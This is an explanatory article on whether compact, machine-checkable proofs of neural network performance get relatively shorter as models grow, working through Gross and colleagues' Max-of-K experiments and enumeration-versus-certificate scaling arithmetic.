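# Do short proofs of neural network behavior get relatively shorter or longer as models grow?

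## What a behavioral certificate is and how its compression is measured

A behavioral certificate is a machine-checkable proof that a particular trained neural network meets a stated bound on its behavior, for example that it answers correctly on at least 90% of a given set of inputs. The certificate accounts for every input in the set, whereas testing a random sample supports a similar claim with some statistical confidence but can miss rare failures. The simplest method of proof, called enumeration or brute force, is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. This works for any network, but the computation required rises quickly as the set grows. Someone who knows how the network arrives at its answers can sometimes write a much shorter proof. Such knowledge comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's learned numbers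 into an algorithm a person can follow.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* and tested it on very small networks trained to pick the largest number in a list. Most earlier verification work had either dealt with local robustness, meaning that small changes to one input don't change the answer, or given statistical guarantees about a training procedure. Gross and colleagues instead proved a guarantee about the average performance of one trained network over a whole distribution of inputs, using far less computation than checking every input would take. We don't yet know whether that saving would grow or shrink in bigger networks, and the answer depends a good deal on what one measures.

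### What a forward pass costs

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it multiplies by, and training determines their values. Current language models and the networks Gross and colleagues studied are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The longest sequence it accepts is its context length. The network turns each token into a row of numbers, and the length of that row is the network's width. The rows pass through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. A typical layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The network then scores every entry in the vocabulary and predicts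 the one with the highest score.

A forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output, takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, works through an example with 64 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. That model has about 16 billion parameters, so a forward pass takes roughly 32 billion FLOPs per token. Attention takes additional FLOPs to compare tokens with each other, which uses no parameters, but by the guide's arithmetic these dominate only once the context is more than about eight times the width. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so only that fraction counts.

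The main network in the 2024 experiments is tiny by comparison, with 8,320 parameters. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, a vocabulary of 64 numbers, a width of 32 and a context length of 4. Yet it could receive any of 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences.

### The proof template

The claim to prove is that the network's average score is at least some number *b*:

$$\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[f(l, M(t))] \ge b$$

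Here *M* is the network, *t* an input, *l* its correct label, *D* the distribution the inputs come from, and *f* a scoring rule. If *f* gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is accuracy. Other scoring rules can be used, and *D* can include inputs an adversary might choose.

Gross and colleagues build the proof from two parts. The first is a computation, *C*, which takes in a network's weights and returns a number. The second, *Q*, is a general argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true average score. The certificate for a particular network is *Q* together with the trace of running *C* on that network's weights, which records every step of the arithmetic. The bound *b* is the number *C* returns.

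Enumeration fits the template easily. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from a talk on the method, gives a five-line *C* that loops over all possible sequences, counts the ones the network gets right, and divides by the total. The slides leave *Q* as an exercise. A *C* that needs less computation might never run the network from end to end. It could multiply a few of the weight matrices together, find their largest and smallest entries, and use those to work out how often a wrong answer could possibly win. This kind of *C* needs a more substantial *Q*.

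Because *Q* must hold for all weights, a mistaken theory of the network cannot produce a false certificate. If *C* relies on the network attending mostly to one token, and the network does not, *C* returns a low number. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation, which plays the role of the theory, and returns a worst-case bound. The verifier uses the explanation as a hint, and the bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong.

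*Q* may run to some pages of mathematics, but it is the same for every network of a given design. The trace is different for each network and is nearly always far longer. Even listing a network's parameters takes much more room than any reasonable *Q*, and in the toy setting, the most compact certificates still need about two million operations. So Gross and colleagues ignore *Q* and take the cost of running *C*, in FLOPs, as the certificate length. (This presumes a proof system in which checking time is proportional to the length of the proof. Where it is not, they count the steps of the checking.)

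A certificate's length does not include the work of finding it. In the podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross explained that a compact proof is one that is quick to check, however long someone spent studying the network beforehand. The 2024 experiments apply this convention even to small steps. Where a proof uses a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces, the count includes only the computation needed to confirm that the pieces are valid and multiply back to the original. One kind of proof Gross described begins by running every data point through the model and recording what happens inside, so finding that certificate takes more computation than enumeration would have. A short certificate may therefore have taken a lot of computation to produce, and its length is better read as a measure of how much of the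 network's structure someone has understood.

The certificates in the 2024 work are not fully machine-checked. *C* is an ordinary program and *Q* is an argument on paper, though Gross thinks a proof assistant could handle both. *Q* also assumes exact real arithmetic, while computers round, and Gross and colleagues left bounding the difference to later work. *TorchLean* (2026) provides some of what is missing. It defines neural networks inside Lean 4, a proof assistant, with explicit rules for finite precision, and it checks certificates against the same definition used to run the network. If the two definitions differed even slightly, for instance in an attention mask, a valid proof could be about the wrong computation.

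### Tightness and the straight-line baseline

A short proof is easy to get if the bound can be loose. For example, "accuracy is at least 0%" holds for every network and takes no computation to check, but it is vacuous, meaning that it gives almost no information about the network. Gross and colleagues therefore measure a bound's tightness by dividing the certified bound by the true value. Tightness is 1 for enumeration and near 0 for a vacuous bound.

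A family of certificates between those extremes uses no understanding of the network. For example, running the network on half of the inputs can prove at most 50% accuracy, since the network might get every unchecked input wrong. In general, checking *n* inputs out of *N* proves an accuracy of at most *n/N*. The proof writer can choose inputs that the network gets right, so the bound rises linearly with the number of inputs checked until it reaches the true accuracy. An explanation is useful here only if it leads to a certificate that proves a higher accuracy with the same amount of compute.

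The compression ratio is the length of a proof by enumeration divided by the length of the certificate. Checking half the inputs gives a ratio of 2 at a tightness of about 0.5, and checking a thousandth of them gives a ratio of 1,000 at about 0.001. On the rising part of the line, ratio times tightness always equals one over the true accuracy, which is close to 1 for a good network. A ratio of 1,000 is therefore uninformative without the tightness, though it would be a real achievement at a tightness of 0.9.

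Pessimizing means assuming the worst possible value for anything the proof does not explain. Its crudest form is counting unchecked inputs as failures. More efficient certificates pessimize over parts of the network. Interpretability researchers commonly test an explanation by ablation, in which they replace the parts they consider irrelevant with zeros or typical values and check whether the behavior persists. A proof must instead assume those parts take whatever values would most disrupt the behavior. In his conversation with Filan, Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. Describing the growth processes is not enough, because one would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison that can kill at tiny doses.

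Pessimizing makes a certificate shorter but less tight. Gross and colleagues expect some trade-off of this kind in any network that is not losslessly compressible, however good the explanation. In their four-number task, reducing tightness from about 0.95 to about 0.70 makes the certificate 16 times shorter. Compression ratios are therefore comparable only at similar tightness. Comparing the tighter kind of certificate on a small network with the looser kind on a large one would show compression improving with scale, when the improvement actually came from the loss of tightness.

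Compression figures also depend on which inputs the claim covers. A sequence-space baseline enumerates every possible token sequence up to the context length, and for a language model most of these would be gibberish. A dataset baseline enumerates only a fixed, finite set of data points. The sequence-space baseline is usually many orders of magnitude larger, so a certificate measured against it will appear to achieve much more compression.

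### Compressing a proof and compressing a network

Gross points out that a certificate compresses the record of running the network on every input. The network itself may compress quite differently, so a certificate's compression doesn't measure how simple the network is. For example, if a network always outputs the largest of its inputs, "it computes the maximum" is about as short as a description of its behavior can be, but it doesn't help prove that these particular weights do so. Compressing the weights into a smaller file wouldn't help much either, because enumeration would still need as many forward passes.

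A bigger object can also give a shorter proof. Interpretability researchers often train a sparse dictionary, a large set of "features" of which only a few are active on any one input, to stand in for the numbers inside a network. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that reconstructs many layers at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses one with 1,536 features, about 20 of them active on a typical token, for a story-writing model whose width is 768. Widening a network in this way could give it many more parameters than the original. Gross described this to Filan as decompressing the network, but each input would involve less work. If the features also act more or less independently, a proof can check them one at a time or in pairs, and there are far fewer features than data points.

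For now this is an argument in principle, because current crosscoders leave errors too large for a non-vacuous bound on a whole language model, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* acknowledges.

### What it would mean for certificates to improve with scale

A network can get larger in at least four ways, which need not affect certificates in the same way. First, its inputs can get longer. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by the vocabulary size, while the number of parameters hardly changes. Second, its vocabulary and width can grow, which enlarges the weight matrices. Third, it can have more layers, so an error that the proof cannot account for in one layer can grow through more later layers. The slides from Topos Institute list complexity exponential in the number of layers among the open problems. Fourth, it can have learned more. Two networks of the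 same shape may hold different numbers of facts and skills in their weights, and a tight proof has to account for all those that affect the score.

The question about scale is whether the compression ratio rises or falls as networks grow in one of these four ways, if their certificates are all roughly equally tight.

A second quantity, certificate length per parameter, is easy to confuse with the first. Write *P* for the number of parameters in use on each token, *N* for the number of tokens that enumeration has to process, and *L* for the certificate length. Leaving aside the extra cost of attention, enumeration takes about 2*PN* FLOPs, so

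$$\text{compression ratio} \approx \frac{2PN}{L} = \frac{2N}{L/P}$$

If *N* stays fixed, the two measures are equivalent, and the ratio improves exactly when length per parameter falls. If *N* grows along with the network, they can disagree. In an invented example, a network with a million parameters has a certificate of 10⁹ FLOPs for a set of a million tokens. Its ratio is 2,000, and its length per parameter is 1,000 FLOPs. A second network has 100 million parameters and a certificate of 10¹² FLOPs for a set of a billion tokens. Its ratio is 100 times higher, at 200,000, but its length per parameter is also 10 times higher, at 10,000 FLOPs.

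Gross's target for a very good explanation is a certificate whose length is on the order of *P* + *N*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *N* the number of data points. Enumeration needs *P* × *N*. Checking such a certificate would take little more than one look at each parameter and each data point. With a billion parameters and ten billion tokens, the product is 10¹⁹ and the sum is about 10¹⁰. If certificates stayed near this target as *P* and *N* grew together, their compression ratio would rise and their length per parameter would stay roughly constant.

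## How fast enumeration grows compared with model size

A certificate close to Gross's target of *P* + *N* would grow in step with the model and the data. Enumeration can grow much faster, and the argument that scale favors certificates starts from that difference. If a network has a vocabulary of *v* tokens and a context length of *k*, it can receive *v*^*k* different full-length sequences. (Shorter sequences add almost nothing to the total.)

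Gross told Filan that enumerating every list of four numbers in the toy task takes a minute or a minute and a half, and that lists of 20 would take something like the training time of GPT-4. If the vocabulary stays at 64, that comparison greatly understates the time. The 16 extra numbers multiply the number of lists by 64¹⁶, or 2⁹⁶, which turns a minute into about 10²³ years.

### Counting sequences in bits

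For language models the counts are too large to write out, so it is easier to compare exponents:

$$v^k = 2^{\,k \log_2 v}$$

GPT-2, released in 2019, has a context length of 1,024 tokens, and *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) gives the vocabulary of its tokenizer as 50,257. Each token therefore carries about 15.6 bits, and GPT-2 can receive about 2^16,000 input sequences. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 and a context of one million tokens can receive about 2^17,600,000. Nearly all of the increase comes from the longer context, because the larger vocabulary adds only two bits per token.

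Those round numbers are close to real ones. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. The model card for Kimi K3, a large open model from 2026, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 and a context of 1,048,576 tokens, which gives roughly 2^18,100,000 possible sequences. Running the network on each sequence adds only about 60 to the exponent, so the network's size barely affects the total computation.

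### How contexts and parameter counts have grown

The research organization Epoch AI found that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year between mid-2023 and June 2025. Google's PaLM 2-M accepted 8,000 tokens in May 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000 that November, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout accepted 10 million in April 2025. The big open models of 2026 have not kept up that pace. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro each accept about a million tokens.

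A model can't necessarily use all of a long context window. Epoch AI also estimated the longest input at which each model still reaches 80% accuracy on two long-context benchmarks, and for Llama 4 Scout it was about 460 tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000, there are about 2^176,000,000 sequences of 10 million tokens, the advertised window, and about 2^8,100 sequences of 460. A developer can therefore enlarge the sequence-space baseline enormously by advertising a longer window, even if the network makes little use of the extra tokens.

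Parameter counts have changed less regularly, and for closed models most of the figures are estimates. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) traces the growth from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, though OpenAI never published the GPT-4 figure. Erdil argued from serving speeds and prices that the trend had then reversed, with about 200 billion parameters in GPT-4o and 400 billion in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He thought the GPT-4o estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4.

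Growth did resume among open models, whose sizes are public. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with one trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. The Moonshot AI team that built Kimi K3 says it was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion (Kimi, 2026). A trillion is still a typical size for a large release. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that Mistral had released open weights for its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 model.

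*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts they can recall. Li asked 93 open models of known size the same questions, fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of the parameter count, and used that line to estimate the closed models' sizes. The estimate is about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (90% interval 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and about 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (1.1 to 11.2 trillion). These estimates are rough, as the wide intervals show. Only two open models anchor the line above a trillion parameters, and the method underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer. An earlier version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion, which *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* disputed.

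The consultancy Omdia has a lower estimate. It puts growth in frontier parameter counts at only about 5% a year since 2021, after more than 100-fold growth in the two years before, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). The disagreement makes little difference here. Over the seven years from GPT-2 to Kimi K3, parameter counts went from about 1.5 billion, or 2³⁰, in GPT-2's largest version to about 2⁴¹, while the number of possible sequences went from 2^16,000 to 2^18,100,000.

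### Why almost any certificate wins

Enumeration grows so fast that any certificate whose length is polynomial in the size of the model, meaning at most some fixed power of it, will be shorter than enumeration, and the power hardly matters. If a certificate for Kimi K3 took as many FLOPs as the hundredth power of its parameter count, it would take about 2^4,100 FLOPs, which no computer could ever perform, but the compression ratio would still be over 2^18,000,000.

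The formulas from the toy task behave in the same way. Gross and colleagues give the cost of enumeration as proportional to *v*^(*k*+1)*kd*, where *d* is the width. Their simplest shortcut uses the fact that the network finds its answer by attending to a single token, and treats everything else as error. It only has to consider combinations of three tokens, so its cost is proportional to *v*³*k*². Dividing one by the other gives

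$$\frac{v^{k+1}kd}{v^3k^2} = \frac{v^{k-2}\,d}{k}$$

This ratio grows exponentially with *k*, and for lists of four numbers the measured saving is already about four million-fold. But the compute the shortcut needs also grows, as *v*³*k*². With Kimi K3's vocabulary and context length, that is about 4.5 × 10²⁷. Training DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOPs, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token. The saving over enumeration would be huge if this shortcut worked on a large language model, which has many layers and a far messier task, but checking the certificate would still take several hundred times as much compute as that training run.

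A high ratio also doesn't mean that the certificate proves anything useful. Some of the shorter proofs in the 2024 experiments approximate the network's direct path, through which the last token affects the output without attention, and then bound the rest. One version bounds the rest using singular values alone. It takes about 2²¹ FLOPs against 2⁴⁷ for enumeration, a ratio of about 67 million, and certifies an average accuracy of 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Another version uses a cleverer bound and certifies 63%. Its length is the same to the nearest power of two, so the compression ratio doesn't distinguish the two proofs, and a longer context would raise it for both.

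A better argument for expecting short certificates is based on how much a network can store. Kimi K3 keeps its weights at about four bits each, so it holds around 10¹³ bits. A table with a separate answer for each possible input would need 2^18,100,000 entries. The network must therefore treat huge numbers of inputs in the same way, and Gross thinks this is what makes shorter proofs possible at all. A proof could handle each group of similar inputs as a single case. This is a good reason to look for such groups, but it doesn't guarantee that a proof can describe them briefly, or that the errors within each group will be small enough to give a non-vacuous bound.

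It is also unclear what one would try to prove about a language model over all sequences. Every list of numbers has a largest member, so accuracy on the toy task is defined for every input, but most of a language model's possible inputs are gibberish with no correct continuation. The sequence-space baseline is better suited to claims such as that a model never produces a certain output, whatever the input. Gross told Filan that the same proof strategy can handle such claims, because a proof that splits inputs into cases can weight the cases in any way, but that the bounds might get much worse.

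### The same sums for a fixed dataset

With a dataset baseline, the numbers are much smaller. Dividing the cost of enumeration by that of the ideal certificate, and leaving out constant factors, gives

$$\text{ideal ratio} \approx \frac{PN}{P+N}$$

The result is always below both *P* and *N*. If the dataset stays fixed while the network grows, the ratio levels off. On a test set of a million tokens, for example, even an ideal certificate could be at most about a million times shorter than enumeration, however large the network, because checking it would still require reading the weights.

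The training set is a more natural choice for a dataset that grows with the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a given amount of training compute, a model does best with about 20 tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla rule). Setting *N* = 20*P* gives an ideal ratio of 20*P*/21, or about 0.95*P*. A network with ten times the parameters could then have a certificate that saves ten times as much, so the potential saving grows linearly with network size rather than exponentially.

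Developers have since moved well away from 20 tokens per parameter. Erdil attributes this mainly to the high cost of serving a popular model, which makes it cheaper overall to train a smaller one for longer. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8.59-billion-parameter model trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, or about 1,200 per parameter. For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio depends on whether one counts all parameters or only those active on each token. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*, gives about 91 tokens per total parameter for DBRX, a 2024 model from Databricks. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* puts the training data for DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 33 trillion tokens, which is about 21 per total parameter but 670 per active one.

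The last column of the table below is the computation needed for enumeration, which depends on active parameters, divided by the computation needed to read all the parameters and tokens once.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Ideal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX (2024) | 132 billion | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 91 | 330 | 36 billion |
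| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 | 30 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 | 47 billion |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 1,200 | 1,200 | 8.6 billion |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B (2026) | 32 billion | 3.8 billion | 10.5 trillion | 330 | 2,700 | 3.8 billion |

The ideal ratio is close to the number of active parameters in every row. Training for longer barely changes it, because at 20 tokens per parameter a dense model is already within 5% of the ceiling. The ratio depends mainly on how many parameters each token uses, and that number has not grown much among the largest models. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters on every token in 2020, whereas Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. On this baseline, the most that a certificate could save per token is lower for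 Kimi K3 than for GPT-3, even though Kimi K3 is 16 times larger. We can't calculate the ratio for closed models, because Li's method estimates total parameters and the developers don't publish the active number.

Longer training does affect the other measure, certificate length per parameter. For a dense model the ideal length per parameter is 1 + *N*/*P*, which is 21 under the Chinchilla rule and about 1,200 for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model. In both cases, most of the certificate would consist of reading the data. Length per parameter could therefore rise between two such models solely because of the larger dataset, with no change in how well anyone understands the networks.

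It isn't known whether certificates near *P* + *N* exist for useful bounds. According to Gross, a proof that short for the toy network would have to avoid even multiplying the weight matrices together. A certificate could be considerably longer than *P* + *N* and still save a lot of computation. Multiplying out the matrices that link every token in the vocabulary to every other takes about *v*²*d* steps. For Solar Open 2, which has a width of 4,096, that is around 1.6 × 10¹⁴, or over 600 times its total parameter count of 250 billion. Yet this is no more computation than running the model on about 11,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of a training set of trillions. But Gross told Filan that nonlinear steps between the matrices can make the work equivalent to doing all the forward passes again. *P* + *N* is also harder to reach with a proof based on a crosscoder, because the computation required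 would grow with the square of the number of features.

Enumerating all inputs was already infeasible for GPT-2, so a guarantee over all inputs to a modern language model has to come from the structure of the network. The growth of sequence space can't show that such guarantees are getting easier to find. Showing that would require certificates that stay equally tight for larger networks while their length grows no faster than the number of parameters, plus the size of the dataset if the claim is about one.

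## Max-of-K: certificates measured as inputs get longer

We can calculate how fast enumeration grows, but finding out how long and how tight certificates are for longer inputs requires building them. Gross and colleagues did this for Max-of-*K*, their toy task of picking the largest of *K* numbers. They first trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, on lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, the longest lists for which full enumeration was still feasible. They then trained 604 more: 151 each for lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and 151 for lists of 10 numbers from 0 to 127.

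All 755 networks have the same one-layer design, with a width of 32. Each of the *K* = 4 networks trained on 384,000 random lists, under 2.5% of all possible lists, in less than an hour on a single processor. On average, they get 99.92% of all possible lists right. They saw so few of these in training that they must have learned a general method.

### What the networks learned

The network gives its answer at the last position in the list, as a score for each of the 64 possible numbers. Part of each score comes along the direct path from the last number, and the rest comes from the attention head. In the head, one set of matrices (the QK circuit) determines how much attention each number in the list receives, and another (the OV circuit) determines how an attended number changes the scores. Gross and colleagues multiplied out the matrices in each circuit to get two 64-by-64 tables they could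 read directly.

In the first table, a number's attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by one, and it hardly depends on which number comes last in the list. The network then applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the list 12, 57, 60, 31, for example, 60 gets about 40 times as much attention as 57, and 12 and 31 get almost none.

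The second table shows that attending to a number raises its score, on average by about 22 more than it raises any other number's score. This does not hold for numbers below about 7, but they are the largest in only around 0.01% of lists. The direct path and the order of the list have small effects. The network therefore finds the maximum by attending to it far more than to anything else and then copying it.

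### The cubic proof

A proof that the network gets a list right must show that every wrong answer scores lower than the true maximum. A wrong answer's score minus the maximum's score is the sum of three contributions, from the direct path, the positions and the numbers themselves. The proof can bound each one separately and add the bounds. The direct path's contribution comes from a table. The positions contribute little, so the proof assumes that all the attention goes to the worst position.

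The numbers' contribution is an average weighted by attention, so a useful proof has to account for how much attention each number gets. A very quick proof can skip this step by assuming that all the attention goes to the most misleading number in the list, which gives a valid bound because an average can never exceed its largest member. That proof certifies an accuracy of 0%, because it assumes that the maximum gets no attention.

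Gross and colleagues do this with a replacement argument. Suppose that two positions in a list hold different numbers, *x* and *y*. One could change the *y* to an *x*, or the *x* to a *y*. Writing *s* for the numbers' contribution to the wrong answer's lead, they proved that one of these always holds:

$$s_{x,x} \le s_{x,y} \le s_{y,y} \quad\text{or}\quad s_{y,y} \le s_{x,y} \le s_{x,x}$$

If one replacement makes the list easier for the network, the other makes it harder. The authors call this a convexity property, because the hardest cases lie at the extremes. Repeating the harder replacement can turn any list into one that is at least as hard and has at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number, and one other number that fills the remaining places. They call such a list a pure sequence.

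For the list 12, 57, 60, 31, the proof keeps the 60 and the final 31 and replaces the other two numbers. If the network is right on 12, 12, 60, 31 and on 57, 57, 60, 31, it must be right on the original list.

The order of the numbers still matters slightly, because some positions attract a little more attention than others. The number of steps needed to check every order grows as (*K* − 1) factorial. A similar argument about swapping two positions shows that, in the worst order, the copies of the third number occupy either the positions that attract the most attention or those that attract the least, so the proof checks only those two arrangements.

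The program then goes through every combination of maximum, last number and number of copies, *c*. For each combination it tests all the possible third numbers and counts how many pass. If *n* of them pass, then the network is right on every list whose other numbers all come from those *n*, and the program adds this many lists to its total:

$$\binom{K-1}{c}\, n^{c}$$

With a vocabulary of *v* numbers, there are about *v*³*K* cases, and the softmax in each takes about *K* steps, for a total of about *v*³*K*² steps. For lists of four numbers, the loops cover about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million lists.

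### How little understanding this takes

The cubic proof barely uses the mechanism the networks learned. It doesn't assume that larger numbers get more attention or that the head copies what it attends to. It relies on the paths adding together and the head outputting a weighted average, which are true of any network of this design, and on the right answer depending only on the largest number. The weak effect of position matters only because it means that assuming the worst case about position loosens the bound very little. The program then checks the tables entry by entry.

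Gross and colleagues use unexplained dimensionality to measure how much a proof leaves to this kind of checking. It is the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behavior if the structure the proof assumes is right. Enumeration assumes no structure, so it needs 64 scores for each of 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs three 64-by-64 tables (for attention, copying and the direct path) and two small tables for position, which together hold 12,800 values, or about 2¹⁴.

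For lists of 20 numbers, enumeration leaves 2¹²⁶ values unexplained, while the cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴. The first and shallowest piece of understanding therefore removes the exponential growth, and deeper knowledge of the mechanism can only reduce the polynomial growth that remains.

### What the cheaper proofs give up

The factor of *v*³ would still require a lot of computation with a large vocabulary. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 sub-cubic strategies, which avoid looping over every combination of three numbers, and these do require an understanding of the mechanism.

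One saving comes from no longer testing each third number separately. Instead, the proof sets a gap, groups all the numbers at least that far below the maximum, and uses the worst case for the whole group. This works because attention falls off so fast below the maximum that the exact values of the other numbers matter only when they are close to it. In one closely examined network, a smaller number with full attention could typically favor a wrong answer by about 43 points, while the maximum usually favored itself by at least 7. A number one step below the maximum gets 3.4 times less attention, which reduces its effect to about 13 points, still enough to change the answer. Three steps below, the effect is about 1 point.

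The gaps are typically between 1 and 5. The proof doesn't cover lists with another number inside the gap, which make up about 6.9% of lists for this network. A simple search for the best gaps takes longer than enumeration, but the certificate only has to store the gaps and check that they work.

Handling the direct path and the attention head separately also shortens the proof. However, both depend on the last number in the list, and a proof that assumes the worst case for each may assume two different last numbers at once, which loosens the bound. To limit this, the proof includes the average effect over all last numbers exactly and assumes the worst only about deviations from that average. The bound loosens only slightly when the deviations are small.

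The remaining savings come from not multiplying out the large matrices. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, so the rows of the attention table are nearly identical. This makes the table close to rank one (its largest singular value is about 620 times the second), meaning that a single column multiplied by a single row closely approximates it. The proof can use this approximation and bound the error. It can treat the direct path similarly. The authors found no such shortcut for the copying table, so every version of the proof still multiplies it out, which takes on the order of *v*²*d* operations, where *d* is the width. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the separate matrices produce the copying.

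The table gives the average certified accuracy for several of these proofs.

| Proof | *K* = 5 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-cubic | 0.705 | 0.674 | 0.561 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 0.405 | 0.539 | 0.486 |
| Simplified attention table | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.547 |
| Simplified direct path | 0.649 | 0.639 | 0.538 |
| Both simplified | 0.628 | 0.625 | 0.526 |
| Both simplified, without multiplying out their matrices | 0.335 | 0.390 | 0.321 |

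Simplifying both parts loses about 8 percentage points at *K* = 5 but only 3.5 at *K* = 20. For longer lists, most of the loss comes from the steps that all the sub-cubic proofs share. The proofs in the last row do much worse because worst-case errors compound when a proof bounds each matrix separately.

These simplifications hardly change the measured compute. At *K* = 5, every proof in the table takes 2²¹ or 2²² FLOPs, because the matrix products are a small part of the computation with a vocabulary of 64 numbers and a width of 32. The simplifications would make compute grow more slowly as vocabulary and width increase, but this experiment barely tests that.

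The bounds also depend on how well the simplified picture fits a network. Gross and colleagues compared networks under the same proof, which holds the certificate length fixed, and found that those with attention tables closer to rank one tended to get tighter bounds. For one version of the proof, closeness to rank one accounts for 41% of the variation in bounds between networks at *K* = 4, but 22% at *K* = 20.

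### Results for longer lists

The same proofs run on longer lists without new mathematics. Gross and colleagues stress that their strategies transfer across all 151 random seeds and four values of *K*. In the table below, the compression ratio is for the cubic proof, and all compute figures are in FLOPs, rounded to a power of two.

| List length | Numbers available | Enumeration | Cubic proof | Cubic bound | Compression ratio | Sub-cubic bound |
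|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2²² | 0.702 |
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 0.941 | 2²⁸ | 0.705 |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 0.914 | 2⁵⁸ | 0.674 |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 0.884 | 2¹¹⁹ | 0.561 |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 0.882 | 2⁶⁵ | 0.622 |

As lists grow from 4 numbers to 20, enumeration takes 2¹⁰¹ times as much computation, while the cubic proof becomes only 16 times longer. The cubic proof for 20 numbers runs in under two minutes. Enumerating those lists would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, by the paper's estimate.

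Over the same range, the cubic bound falls from 0.953 to 0.884. The networks' true accuracy is at least 0.995 throughout, so the bound nearly equals its tightness. This loss of tightness can explain only a tiny part of the rise in the compression ratio. At *K* = 4, using the sub-cubic proof instead lowers the bound by 25 percentage points but makes the certificate only 16 times shorter. Over the full range, the cubic proof's ratio rises by a factor of 2⁹⁷ while its bound falls by 7 points.

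The cubic certificate gets longer relative to the size of the network, even though it gets far shorter relative to enumeration. Each extra list position adds only 32 parameters, so the network grows from 8,320 parameters to 8,832. The certificate grows from about 4,000 FLOPs per parameter to about 61,000, an increase of about 15 times.

The 128-number run doubles the vocabulary and keeps the list length at ten. This makes the cubic certificate eight times longer, because its length scales with *v*³, and makes enumeration about a thousand times longer. The ratio rises from 2⁵⁸ to 2⁶⁵, and the bound drops from 0.914 to 0.882. This loss of tightness is about the same as when the list length doubles from 10 to 20.

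The ratios for the shortest lists overstate how much the convexity argument reduces the work. At *K* = 4, the cubic proof considers only about 94 times fewer cases than enumeration, although the reported ratio is about four million. The rest comes from doing less computation per case, because the cubic proof calculates its tables once and then looks values up, which an enumeration could also do. At *K* = 20, the cubic proof considers about 1.6 million cases instead of 2¹²⁰ lists, so the number of cases alone falls by a factor of around 2⁹⁹.

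The FLOP counts for enumeration are also somewhat high. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, enumerating lists of four numbers would take about 2⁴⁰ FLOPs, not 2⁴⁷. An earlier version of Gross and colleagues' paper reported 2⁴⁰, along with higher *K* = 4 bounds of 0.985 for the cubic proof and 0.832 for the sub-cubic one. Applying the two-FLOP rule throughout would lower the exponents in the ratio column by 7 to 10, which hardly affects the trend.

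### Why the bounds loosen

The networks themselves get only slightly worse on longer lists. At *K* = 20 their estimated error rate is about 0.5%, but the cubic proof leaves 11.6% of lists uncertified. The networks must get nearly all of those uncertified lists right.

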